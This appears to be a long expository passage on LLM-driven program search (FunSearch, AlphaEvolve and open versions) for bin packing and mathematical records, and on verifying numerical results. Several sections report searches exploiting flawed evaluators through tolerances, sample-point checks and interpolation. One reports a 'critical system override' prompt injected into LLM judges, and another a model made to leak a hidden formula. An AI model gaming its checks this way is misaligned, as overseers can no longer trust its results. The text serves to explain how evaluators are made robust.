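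Bin packing means fitting items of various sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, the items arrive one at a time, and the program must place each one before seeing the next. The *first fit* rule puts the item in the first bin with enough room, while *best fit* chooses the fullest such bin. In FunSearch, the evolving function scores every bin that has room, and the skeleton puts the item in the bin with the highest score.

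Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out how one evolved function packs items of size 20 to 100 into bins of capacity 150. It puts each item in a bin where at most 7 units would remain free, if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the first bin where more than 21 units would remain free, opening a new bin if necessary. It never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units, which would waste space because almost no item could fill it.

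Suppose two bins have 70 and 95 units free, and items of 60, 70 and 35 arrive:

| Item | Space left by best fit | Space left by the evolved rule |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10, 95 | 70, 35 |
| 70 | 10, 25 | 0, 35 |
| 35 | 10, 25, 115 (new bin) | 0, 0 |

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested evolved rules on four public datasets, OR1 to OR4, which have these item sizes and increasing numbers of items. They evolved another rule for bins of capacity 100 and item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, here clustered around 40. The table gives the percentage of bins used beyond a lower bound on the number needed if all items were known in advance.

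| Dataset | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 6.42 | 5.81 | 5.30 |
| OR2 | 6.45 | 6.06 | 4.19 |
| OR3 | 5.74 | 5.37 | 3.11 |
| OR4 | 5.23 | 4.94 | 2.47 |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23 | 3.98 | 0.68 |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20 | 3.90 | 0.32 |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00 | 3.79 | 0.03 |

### A score on samples is an estimate

The verifier counts the bins used in each test exactly, but a packing rule is meant for items that have not arrived yet. The rule's score on sample sequences only estimates how it will do on others, and the estimate is good only if the others resemble the samples. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* notes that programs evolved for particular instances tend not to work well on further ones. This is not a problem for cap sets, because a program that builds a record cap set in eight dimensions has succeeded even if it fails in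 nine.

The tests above used longer sequences than the training did, but the same distributions of item sizes. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, ran five evolved rules, three of them from FunSearch, and five hand-designed ones on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. Best fit performed best, using on average 5.85% more bins than the lower bound. FunSearch's Weibull rule used on average 113.21% more and was the worst of the ten on every dataset, including one whose sizes followed a Weibull distribution with different parameters. Adjusting the constants in the evolved rules hardly helped.

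The rule with the 7-unit and 21-unit thresholds came second overall. This may be weak evidence of its quality, because many of the datasets have bins with capacities of 1,000 or more. Most placements in those bins leave over 21 units free, and the rule then behaves like first fit. It can do badly when the thresholds matter. For example, with items of size 1 and bins of capacity 150, it would fill each bin to 128 and then open another, using 17% more bins than necessary.

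A tailored rule would suit a data centre whose jobs keep the same mix of sizes, though its operator would have to notice when the mix changed. Romera-Paredes and colleagues expected automatically tailored algorithms to become common practice.

Herrmann and Pallez also dispute that the evolved rules are easy to understand. The Weibull rule is only a few lines long, but one line subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score. They had to run experiments to discover that the rule avoids leaving gaps smaller than about 20, a number that doesn't appear in the code.

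Herrmann and Pallez then wrote a simple rule with two adjustable thresholds, one for a tight fit and one for the smallest gap worth leaving. After a few minutes of tuning on a laptop, the rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's when item sizes ranged from 20 to 100, and 0.12% fewer when they followed a Weibull distribution. They take this as a sign that the problems were easy and that nobody had studied them before. The second claim is slightly overstated, since Sim and colleagues took their Weibull dataset from an earlier paper on online packing. Herrmann and Pallez concede that knowing that a rule better than best fit existed may have helped them find theirs.

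## AlphaEvolve and its open versions on mathematical problems, 2025 to 2026

FunSearch could change only one short function inside a fixed program. Its successor AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can rewrite whole files of code, including the search method. AlphaEvolve rewrote the search program that found the 48-product scheme for 4×4 matrices. Over the next 18 months, mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on dozens of other problems, while other groups built open versions and changed parts of the design.

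### How AlphaEvolve works

The user describes the problem, supplies a first program that runs, and writes the evaluator. The first program can be crude, such as a function that always returns the same number. Special comments mark the only blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. The evaluator is usually a Python function that runs the program and returns one or more scores.

Each round follows FunSearch's loop, in which the system draws earlier programs from its database, a language model writes a new one, and the evaluator scores it. But in AlphaEvolve, the model writes the new program by editing one of the earlier ones, the parent, and the prompt includes the others for ideas. The prompt also contains the programs' scores and any background material from the user, which can include whole research papers. For each edit, the model quotes a passage of the parent and writes its replacement,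 so it can change a few lines without retyping the whole program.

Novikov and colleagues combined two Gemini models. The faster model generated most of the proposals, and the slower one occasionally generated better ones.

Evaluation can run in stages, as in most superoptimizers, so that only programs that do well on a small, easy test go on to harder ones. A user can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as how simple a program is, but these grades are much less reliable than exact scores.

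FunSearch drew millions of samples from a small model, and each evaluation could take at most 20 minutes on one processor. Because AlphaEvolve uses the strongest models available, it needs only thousands of samples, so it can spend around 100 hours of computing on each candidate, spread over many machines. At those limits, evaluating a million FunSearch programs takes roughly 330,000 hours of computing, the same as evaluating about 3,300 AlphaEvolve programs.

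### Search mode and generalizer mode

A language model produces candidates very slowly compared with a check that takes a fraction of a millisecond. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly avoided this problem with what they call search mode, in which each evolved program searches for candidates itself. The evaluator gives the program a time limit, such as 100 seconds, and scores it by the best object it finds.

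Suppose the model takes ten seconds to write a program and checking one object takes a tenth of a millisecond. If each program builds a single object, the system tests one object about every ten seconds. If each program searches for 100 seconds, the system tests up to a million objects every 110 seconds, about 90,000 times as many per second.

Each new program starts from the best object found so far and has to improve it. Programs that search widely tend to do best early in a run, and programs that make fine adjustments tend to do best later. A record can therefore come from a chain of different programs, the last of which might not have found it from scratch. A program can also score well by luck, but this can't produce a false record if the evaluator is exact.

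In generalizer mode, the program must build an object for any size *n* and is scored on its performance across many sizes. Researchers hope the model will recognise a pattern in the solutions for small sizes and turn it into a general rule. Georgiev and colleagues found that this worked better when they showed the model earlier solutions only for small *n*. A general rule can be worth far more than a single record, but no finite number of tests can show that it works for every size.

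### Results on 67 problems

Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner of Google DeepMind worked on the study with two university mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao. They took 67 problems from the mathematical literature, some already solved. Most involve finding the largest or smallest possible value of some quantity. In many of these, AlphaEvolve could work on only one of the two bounds, because an example cannot prove that no better one exists.

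According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution for 23 of 67 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on eight. The improvements were small. The ties are hard to interpret because some of the known solutions were already the best possible. The selection of problems also favours the tool, so the counts are weak evidence of how it would perform in mathematics generally.

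The study makes a stronger case for speed. The team took up to a few hours on average to set up a problem, and started a new one every day or two. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta that an expert might have matched any one of the results in a few months, but the team were not experts in many of the fields. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, describes other users, experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions.

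Human advice made a large difference. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve searched for a small Nikodym set in a plane of *q*² points, where *q* is the square of a prime. Every point of the plane must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set. At first AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of *q* log *q* points. The researchers then mentioned in the prompt that a set leaving out about *q*^(3/2) points was possible, without explaining how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out roughly that many points and eventually matched the known result in several ways.

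Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had taken the time to look for. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a new and deep idea.

Some of AlphaEvolve's programs led people to new ideas. In October 2025 a group of mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to search for pairs of permutations that score highly on a measure of complexity called the d-invariant. It produced about 50 lines of code. Jordan Ellenberg, a member of the group, noticed that when the number of items was a power of two, the code shrank to about five lines. The group worked through those lines and found that the permutations lying between each pair formed an enormous hypercube, which nobody had asked for or expected.

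### Kakeya sets, from program to proof

The study's most complete example of a general rule concerns Kakeya sets in finite fields. Here the coordinates of a point are whole numbers modulo a prime *p*, so three-dimensional space has *p*³ points and each line has *p*. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to find the smallest one. The set can be much smaller than the whole space because lines in different directions can share points.

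In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve found several new constructions in three dimensions. One works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Its main part contains the points (*x*, *y*, *z*) for which the two numbers

*y* + *z* + *x*² + *g*  and  *y* − *z* + *x*² + *g*

are both squares modulo *p*, where *g* = (*p* − 1)/4. About half of all numbers modulo *p* are squares, so about a quarter of the points meet both conditions.

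To see why this set contains so many lines, take a line *y* = *bx* + *r*, *z* = *cx* + *s*. Along it, the first number equals

*x*² + (*b* + *c*)*x* + (*r* + *s* + *g*).

If *r* + *s* + *g* equals ((*b* + *c*)/2)², the expression is (*x* + (*b* + *c*)/2)², which is a square at every point of the line. The second number gives a similar condition on *r* − *s*. These two conditions determine *r* and *s*, so the set contains a line for every choice of the slopes *b* and *c*. The construction covers the remaining directions, in which *x* stays constant, by adding some points in the plane *x* = 0.

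The full set has *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8 points. That is 53 of 125 points for *p* = 5 and 266,501 of 1,030,301 for *p* = 101. An earlier theorem shows that any Kakeya set of that kind must have at least 260,145 points when *p* = 101. The best previous construction already had the same first two terms, with an error of up to some multiple of *p*, and AlphaEvolve improved only this last, smallest part.

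The evaluator had counted the points for many large primes, but the claim covers infinitely many primes. The team gave the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which worked out the formula for the size and a proof. They compared the formula with the actual counts for several primes. Then AlphaProof, a Google system that writes Lean proofs, translated the argument into a form that Lean's kernel could check. This worked because the argument was long but elementary, and Lean's mathematical library already contained everything the proof needed.

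In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a set of size

*p*⁴/8 + 19*p*³/32 + 11*p*²/16,

give or take an error that grows no faster than *p*^(3/2). It agrees with a published construction everywhere outside a three-dimensional part of the space, although the team had not supplied that paper. (The language models may have met it in training.) Deep Think's proof connected the size of the set to elliptic curves, equations whose number of solutions modulo *p* varies irregularly from one prime to the next. There was therefore no exact formula to compare with the counts, and the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof. The mathematicians checked it themselves, and did the same for a similar result in five dimensions.

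In every dimension, a computer could run a candidate program and count the points. Confirming that the pattern holds for all the primes it covers became harder in higher dimensions, taking a Lean proof in three dimensions and mathematicians' time in four and five.

### One constant from 2009 to 2026

If two numbers are drawn independently from the same probability distribution on an interval of length ½, their sum lies in an interval of length 1. A perfectly even distribution of the sum would have density 1 everywhere, but no choice of the original distribution achieves this. The first autocorrelation constant is the lowest value that the peak density of the sum can reach or get arbitrarily close to. It matters in the study of Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which every pair has a different sum.

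A search can describe the distribution by *n* heights on equal pieces of the interval. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) gives the score, which should be as low as possible:

2*n* × (largest entry of *a* ∗ *a*) / (sum of the heights)².

The list *a* ∗ *a* contains the products of all pairs of heights, added up by position. Heights 1 and 1 give the list 1, 2, 1 and a score of 4 × 2 / 2² = 2. Heights 2 and 1 give the list 4, 4, 1 and a lower score of 4 × 4 / 3², or about 1.78. The density of the sum consists of straight segments between these entries, so its peak is one of them. Any list of heights therefore proves an upper bound on the constant, apart from rounding errors.

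Mathematicians once conjectured that the constant was π/2, about 1.5708, which a simple curve achieves, but a step function with ten well-chosen heights beats it. Matolcsi and Vinuesa (2009) set the record that stood before AlphaEvolve in *Improved bounds on the supremum of autoconvolutions*. They searched by choosing a promising direction in which to change all the heights at once, then moving the best possible distance in that direction.

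AlphaEvolve beat this record in May 2025. For their larger study, Georgiev and colleagues told it about the 2009 method, and it wrote search programs that used "cubic backtracking". This term usually means shortening a search step that goes too far by fitting a cubic curve to the scores. The programs found a function with 600 steps. The mathematician Damek Davis then tried many optimisation methods and could not improve on it.

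The next two records came from systems that also train the language model during the search, whereas AlphaEvolve changes only the prompts. ThetaEvolve (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies reinforcement learning to a smaller model as the scores come in. It started from AlphaEvolve's function and refined it slightly. TTT-Discover, from *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026), likewise adapts a model's weights to a single problem. It started from scratch and found a 30,000-step function that made a larger improvement, so Davis's lack of success was not a sign that the record was near its limit.

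The last record in the table comes from EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents build on one another's solutions. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*.

| Date | Found by | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Matolcsi and Vinuesa | 1.50992 |
| May 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 1.5053 |
| November 2025 | AlphaEvolve, with the hint | 1.50317 |
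| November 2025 | ThetaEvolve | 1.50314 |
| January 2026 | TTT-Discover | 1.5028629 |
| By May 2026 | Agents on EinsteinArena | 1.5028609 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues put the record before AlphaEvolve slightly lower, at 1.50973. Either way, five records in a year reduced the bound by less than half a percent. A 2017 proof shows that the constant is at least 1.28, so the searches have covered about 3% of the distance between the 2009 record and that limit. Nobody knows how much further the bound can be lowered. Georgiev and colleagues could beat the 2009 record with only a few dollars' worth of calls to a small model.

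### What the open versions changed

Google began offering AlphaEvolve to businesses in 2026, and Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* recommends it especially for NP-complete and NP-hard problems. The software is closed, so researchers who wanted to examine or modify the method built their own versions.

OpenEvolve follows AlphaEvolve closely. Like FunSearch, it keeps several populations of programs that occasionally exchange members. Within each population, it saves the best program of every type, such as the best short one and the best long one. ShinkaEvolve changes how parent programs are chosen, rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones, and adjusts which language models it uses as the search goes on. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open system, which did better than both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets, and equaled or beat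 AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine.

*DeltaEvolve* (Jiang, Ding and Zhu, 2026) changed what goes into the prompt. AlphaEvolve shows the model complete earlier programs, which soon fill the available space. DeltaEvolve shows the parent program in full but replaces most of the others with short notes on what changed and how it affected the score. This reduced the amount of text the models processed by about 37% on average, and the results were as good or better.

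The strongest mathematical result from OpenEvolve concerns Zarankiewicz numbers. One of these is the largest number of ones that can be placed in a table of zeros and ones with 11 rows and 21 columns, if no three rows and three columns may meet in nine ones. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) presents a table with 116 ones. Others had already proved that 117 is impossible, so 116 is the exact answer. A program can verify the table by checking all 219,450 choices of three rows and three columns.

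Each evolved program had to produce two tables. The first earned points for the number of ones it contained, with a bonus for equalling or beating the record, but scored −1 if it broke the rule at all. The second could break the rule, and earned points for breaking it less often than a random table with the same number of ones would. This gave the search some credit for near misses without counting an invalid table as a record.

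Bhan and colleagues also found the exact values for two larger tables, 121 for 11×22 and 132 for 12×22. Each table size cost $15 to $30 in total. They give lower bounds for another 41 sizes, but these bounds are weaker evidence of success because the researchers knew of no published lower bounds for the search to beat. They suggest that many of the 41 bounds may be the best possible. However, the same method reached the known answer for only four of the seven solved sizes they tried, so some of the new bounds are probably too low.

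### Agents that run their own experiments

In the 2025 systems, the language model usually wrote each program in a single reply and could not run any code until the official evaluation. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of each population for the whole search. The agent remembers what it has tried, edits the program, writes small experiments to see how the program behaves, and decides when to submit it for official evaluation.

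AgenticEvolve, whose agent can run its own experiments, was tested on two tasks, one of them FunSearch's online bin packing problem. The agent could not see the sequences used for scoring, but it knew how they had been generated and could make its own. The comparison included OpenEvolve and a version of AgenticEvolve without the experiments, using three inexpensive language models and five runs with each. The full AgenticEvolve produced the best programs on average with every model. It reached the others' final quality with far fewer official evaluations, at a comparable cost.

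Peng and colleagues also tested the programs on new sequences, and AgenticEvolve again did best. But the new sequences had the same mix of item sizes as those used in the search. Evolved packing rules have failed badly when the mix changed, and this test cannot show whether experiments help prevent such failures.

Agents on EinsteinArena, a site that Bianchi and colleagues opened on 19 March 2026, can also see one another's work. For each problem, the site publishes the verifier's code and the best solutions so far, and it has a forum where agents can discuss methods and failed attempts. By May, agents had set records on 11 problems. Most of the improvements were tiny, like the one in the table, but one was large.

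The kissing number in 11 dimensions is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions, the kissing number is 12. In 11 dimensions, the largest known arrangement had 582 spheres for about 40 years, then 592 in 2022 and 593 with AlphaEvolve in 2025. On EinsteinArena, one group's agent submitted an arrangement of 594 spheres with slight overlaps. Another agent shrank the overlaps until they were almost zero and noticed that most of the numbers describing the angles between spheres were nearly whole. Making them exactly whole gave a valid arrangement. Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend the approach to reach 604 spheres.

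Other systems in 2026 added web searches. *EvoDuet* (2026) describes one that evolves its searches together with its solutions. By then, general-purpose language models could find some of the ideas that Georgiev and colleagues had thought AlphaEvolve could not.

The clearest case is the second autocorrelation constant. It uses the same sums of two random numbers, but asks how close their density can come to having a single height wherever it isn't zero. The score is

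(total of the squared density) / (total of the density × its peak),

where "total" means the area under the curve. The score can never exceed 1, and the question was how close to 1 it could get.

AlphaEvolve reached 0.8962 in May 2025 with a 50-step function. Boyer and Li raised this to 0.9016 a month later with 575 steps, and Jaech and Joseph raised it to 0.9414 in August with 2,399. In November, AlphaEvolve set a new record of 0.961 with 50,000 steps. TTT-Discover reached only 0.959. After another year of attempts by several teams, the record on 14 November 2026 was 0.96366.

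That month, Crmarić, Kovač and Rupčić proved in *Sharpness of the Martin-O'Bryant autoconvolution inequality* (2026) that the score can get arbitrarily close to 1. OpenAI's ChatGPT found the proof in a series of largely autonomous chats between June and November. It had access to the internet and to the mathematicians' notes, which included sketches of a construction for a related problem. The mathematicians simplified the argument, and ChatGPT then produced a version that Lean could check.

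In the proof, almost all of the density's area lies in a vast number of separate plateaus of nearly equal height. The functions behind this density are far too large for a numerical search. A function that the proof guarantees will score above 0.99 has more than 10^(10^26) steps. Smaller functions might score as high, but searches over functions with 50,000 steps had not found any. Lean checks the algebra that describes all of the proof's functions at once, so it never has to evaluate one.

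## Rounding errors and rigorous checks of numerical records, 2025 to 2026

A program can check a table of zeros and ones exactly, as Bhan and colleagues did for Zarankiewicz numbers. Many of AlphaEvolve's other problems involve distances, areas and integrals, which computers normally round. In these problems, a search can find candidates that pass the check only because of rounding.

### Tolerances and 26 circles

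Ordinary floating-point numbers keep about 16 significant digits. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so a test of whether the sum equals 0.3 fails. Programmers therefore treat two numbers as equal if they differ by less than a tolerance, such as 10^−6.

Suppose the task is to place 26 circles of any size in a square with sides of length 1, and the score is the sum of their radii. In a good packing, most circles touch their neighbours or the sides of the square, and only the rule against overlaps keeps the score from rising. If the evaluator accepts overlaps of up to 10^−6, a search can take a valid packing, add 5 × 10^−7 to every radius and raise the score by 1.3 × 10^−5. The search can exploit the tolerance without being programmed to, because it keeps whatever scores higher, and the highest scores lie at the limit of what the evaluator allows.

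Shrinking every radius by 10^−6 makes any such packing valid and lowers the score, the sum of the 26 radii, by 2.6 × 10^−5. A claimed gain smaller than that is not established until someone shrinks the circles and compares the scores again. AlphaEvolve's 2025 records for circle packing improved the third decimal place. Georgiev and colleagues report that others have since refined the later decimals, where a tolerance of this size would matter.

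The final check does not need a tolerance. Every floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so a program can use whole-number arithmetic to compare the squared distance between two circles' centres with the square of the sum of their radii. For 26 circles, checking all 325 pairs and 104 distances to walls takes a fraction of a second.

### Exploits in the 67-problem study

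A small tolerance allows only a small false gain in circle packing, but in other problems any tolerance can let a false solution pass. Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. The team used AlphaEvolve to look for a counterexample, and their first evaluator counted distances as equal if they matched to high precision. Tao (2025), in *math discovery at scale*, recalls that AlphaEvolve promptly put many of the points in almost the same place. Two tight clusters of four vertices would pass such a check, because each vertex is almost the same distance from all four vertices in the other cluster.

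The repaired evaluator scales the polygon to a fixed size and divides the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side. Moving clustered points ten times closer together may make the error ten times smaller, but the division then multiplies it by 100, so the result is ten times larger. With this evaluator, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at equal distance from it, which mathematicians already knew about, but none in which every vertex has four.

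Georgiev and colleagues call such behaviour a "cheating phenomenon". One source of it is a condition that must hold everywhere, such as a function being positive, when the evaluator tests it only at sample points. Suppose an evaluator computes a function at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

(*x* − 0.35)² − 0.002

equals 0.0005 at 0.3 and 0.4 and is larger at the other sample points, so it passes. At 0.35 it is −0.002. A finer grid would catch this function, but a search can find one with a narrower dip.

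Numerical estimates of integrals have the same weakness. On the first problem the team tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated its integrals numerically. Every run eventually produced a highly irregular function with an impossibly high score. The team writes that it would now allow only step functions with steps of fixed width, whose integrals are finite sums.

AlphaEvolve also exploited the straight lines that the evaluator drew between points. The problem was to find, for every possible share of linked pairs in a network, the smallest possible share of triples that form triangles. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks, and the evaluator plotted each as a point, connected the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with a smaller area earning a better score. The area soon fell below the true minimum, which the team knew from a theorem of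 Alexander Razborov.

The straight lines caused the error. Splitting a network into two equal groups and joining every pair from different groups gives a pair share of 1/2 and no triangles. Doing the same with three equal groups gives a pair share of 2/3 and a triangle share of 2/9. At a pair share of 7/12, halfway between the two, the straight line gives a triangle share of 0.111, but the minimum from Razborov's formula is 0.119. AlphaEvolve had selected networks that made the lines cut off as much area as possible.

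The repair relies on the facts that adding pairs never removes triangles and that the triangle share rises at most three times as fast as the pair share. At a pair share of 7/12, the two-group network therefore gives an upper bound of 0.25 and the three-group network gives 0.222. The new evaluator used the lowest such bound at each pair share. This overestimates the area, but by less when the networks are closer together, and AlphaEvolve then converged to the correct curve. On an open problem, with no theorem to compare against, a moderate error of the first kind could have been mistaken for a discovery.

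The moving sofa problem is to find the largest shape that can be moved around a right-angled corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve described the sofa's path as a list of positions, but the sofa could cut through a wall between two positions. The team therefore made the steps very small and counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. For a three-dimensional corridor with two turns, they proved that their sofa has a volume of at least 1.81 and estimated its true volume at 1.84. Even the proven volume exceeds the previous record of about 1.77.

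For other problems, the team took precautions. Formulas for the distance between two lines become unreliable when the lines are nearly parallel, so in a search for seven cylinders that all touch one another, the team's evaluator checked that every contact lay inside a fixed cube. In a problem about points lying on lines, rounding makes it impossible to tell whether a point is on a line or just beside it. The team therefore allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines described by fractions, which excluded some arrangements that don't fit such a grid.

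### Language models inside the evaluator

Georgiev and colleagues also tried two evaluators that contained inexpensive language models. In one game, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function, partly by questioning a model that had been given the function and instructed not to reveal it. The search found phrasings that made the model repeat the formula in its answer, and the best programs then competed on how quickly they could extract it. Restricting the model to "yes" and "no" stopped the leak, but its answers to harder questions were still often wrong.

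The other game was a logic puzzle with three guards, one who always tells the truth, one who always lies and one whose honesty depends on the question. Language models played the guards in all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that logically guarantee the top prize of $110, but these earned $83 on average because the models made mistakes. Simpler wording raised the average to $94. The search then produced a manipulative prompt that earned the full $110 by announcing a "critical system override" that ordered every guard to tell the truth.

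This evaluator marked down a correct solution and gave full marks to one that ignored the puzzle's rules. Rounding errors can also make a checker reject correct results or accept wrong ones, but a programmer can usually calculate how large they might be, which nobody can do for the errors in a language model's answers.

### The circle-packing records of 2026

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reports new records for ten circle counts between 101 and 114. The sums of radii were 2.4% to 5.4% larger than those on Packomania, Eckard Specht's record site. Sander's checker shares no code with the program that finds the packings. It allows no overlap, recomputes the sum of radii and shrinks the circles slightly to remove rounding errors. According to Sander, Packomania then accepted all ten records. For 101 circles, the sum increased by 0.125, over a thousand times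 the most that a tolerance of 10^−6 could have added.

These records are sound, but they are weak evidence that using a language model improved Sander's search. The simple program that started the run beat all ten old records before the model proposed anything. The old records were also poor. The best known sum for 102 circles was 5.055, lower than the 5.164 for 101, even though adding a tiny circle to a gap in the 101-circle packing would have beaten it. For 26 and 32 circles, two cases AlphaEvolve had improved in 2025, Sander's system at best matched the records.

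Published coordinates let anyone repeat the checks on a numerical record. Packomania's *The best known packings of unequal circles with integer radii* offers the coordinates of all its packings for download. Google DeepMind's *alphaevolve repository of problems* gives the prompts and verification code for many of the 67 problems, so outsiders can also look for loopholes in the evaluators.

### Problems in which every candidate is valid

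In some problems every candidate is valid, so rounding can affect only the score. One asks for 16 different points in the plane that minimize the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance between any two of them. AlphaEvolve reached √12.889266112, and FICO, which sells optimization software, then reached √12.889246743. The improvement is real because the numbers under the roots differ by about 2 × 10^−5, while ordinary rounding affects roughly the fifteenth digit.

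Any list of nonnegative heights proves a bound on the first autocorrelation constant. The overlap of two sliding blocks of equal width grows and shrinks at a constant rate, so the density has no peaks between the computed entries.

To remove rounding error as well, one can multiply the heights by a large number, round them to whole numbers and compute the score as an exact fraction. The rounding changes the function slightly, but the new function is just as valid. A function with 30,000 steps needs about 450 million multiplications, which a computer can do in minutes.

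Rounding cannot explain the latest record, even without this step. Adding 30,000 positive products directly in floating-point arithmetic causes a relative error of at most a few trillionths, while the agents on EinsteinArena lowered the bound by two millionths.

### Whole-number proofs for kissing spheres

In the kissing problem, the spheres must not overlap, but a search with rounded numbers usually leaves tiny overlaps. For AlphaEvolve's record of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, the evaluator placed spheres of radius 1 at distance 2 from the centre and added up the overlaps. According to Georgiev and colleagues, an arrangement with a total below about 10^−20 could be turned into an exact one.

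Novikov and colleagues give the exact version as a list of 593 points with whole-number coordinates. It relies on a short lemma. Suppose that no point is at the origin, and that the smallest distance between any two points is at least the largest distance from any point to the origin. Then moving each point straight towards or away from the origin until it is at distance 2 gives the centres of a valid arrangement.

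Two of the points and the origin form a triangle. The side between the two points is at least as long as the other sides, so the angle opposite it, at the origin, is at least as large as the other angles. The angles add up to 180°, so this one is at least 60°. Two centres at distance 2 from the origin with at least 60° between them are at least 2 apart, so spheres of radius 1 around them can touch but not overlap.

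In three dimensions, the 12 points with one coordinate equal to 0 and the other two equal to 1 or −1 satisfy the lemma. Each is at a squared distance of 2 from the origin, and any two are at a squared distance of at least 2 from each other. Checking the 66 pairs therefore proves that 12 spheres fit. For 593 points with 11 coordinates each, there are 175,528 pairs. The program compares squared distances, so it never has to round a square root.

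*EinsteinArena* (2026), by Together AI, the company behind the site of that name, reports that staff had to improve the verifier overnight while agents were shrinking the overlaps in what became the 604-sphere record. Floating-point numbers just below 2 are about 2 × 10^−16 apart, so the old verifier could not detect an overlap of, say, 10^−17. The agents reduced the total overlap from 10^−13 to 10^−50.

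Even an error as small as 10^−50 does not prove that a valid arrangement exists nearby, just as a nearly exact matrix multiplication scheme may have no exact counterpart. Only the exact whole-number version proved that the arrangement was valid. Together AI also requires a minimum improvement before a new solution can take first place, so that tiny numerical differences don't count as progress. The best proven upper limit in Georgiev and colleagues' table is 868 spheres, so 604 may be far from the maximum.

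### Interval arithmetic and formal proof

Many numerical solutions have no whole-number version. Georgiev and colleagues searched for spherical designs, which are sets of points on a sphere where the average of every polynomial up to a given degree equals its average over the whole sphere. They found sets of 198 points for degree 19 and 234 for degree 21, fewer than in any published design of the same degree. But their evaluator accepted any error below 10^−8. The researchers call these sets candidates and leave the proof that exact designs exist nearby to future work. The sets do not yet meet the standard for a discovery in Google Research's *AI as a research partner* (2025), which requires either a computer-checkable proof or an expert's confirmation.

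The usual tool for such a proof is *interval arithmetic*. It replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it, and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up after every step. For example, [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7].

Suppose we want to prove that *x*² − *x* + 0.3 is positive for every *x* from 0 to 1. Both *x*² and *x* lie in [0, 1], so the result lies in [−0.7, 1.3]. These bounds are correct but too wide to prove the claim, because the calculation treats the two occurrences of *x* as if they could vary separately. Splitting the range into 25 equal pieces and bounding the function on each one gives a proof. On the piece from 0.48 to 0.52, *x*² is at least 0.2304 and *x* is at most 0.52, so the function is at least 0.0104, and no other piece gives a lower bound. Rewriting the function as (*x* − 0.5)² + 0.05 proves that it is positive in one step. For the function that dipped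 below zero between sample points, this method would not produce a false proof, however many pieces were used.

Evaluating a formula once with intervals takes several times as long as with ordinary numbers, because an interval addition takes two ordinary additions and the simplest method of interval multiplication takes eight ordinary multiplications. Splitting the variables' ranges into pieces takes much more computation when there are many variables. With 25 pieces for each of ten variables, there are about 10^14 boxes to check. This method is therefore best kept for the last few candidates. For a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast floating-point evaluator with a slower one that used exact fractions.

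Interval calculations can also prove that an exact solution exists. The square of 1.414 is below 2 and the square of 1.415 is above 2, so some number between them has a square of exactly 2. Fixed-point theorems allow similar proofs for many equations at once. Mathematicians had already proved that seven cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another, using about four months of processor time for one solution and one month for another. AlphaEvolve found an approximate solution in two hours, with an error of about 10^−23, but a proof would still need a further calculation with intervals.

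Interval programs can contain bugs. A proof assistant avoids relying on them by turning every rounding step into an inequality between fractions, which its kernel checks. The best-known example is the Kepler conjecture, which states that no packing of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that depended on long computer calculations, and after years of work the referees said they were only 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project that completed a formal proof in 2014. Checking its numerical inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours.

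## Programs scored by speed tests and system simulators, 2025 to 2026

A calculation with whole numbers can prove that 604 spheres fit around another, but a program's speed has to be measured by running it. The measured time varies from run to run and depends on the machine and the inputs. Long programs are also usually tested on sample inputs rather than proved correct. The candidate program runs on the same computer as the test harness (the code that starts it, times it and compares its output), so it can sometimes interfere with its own test.

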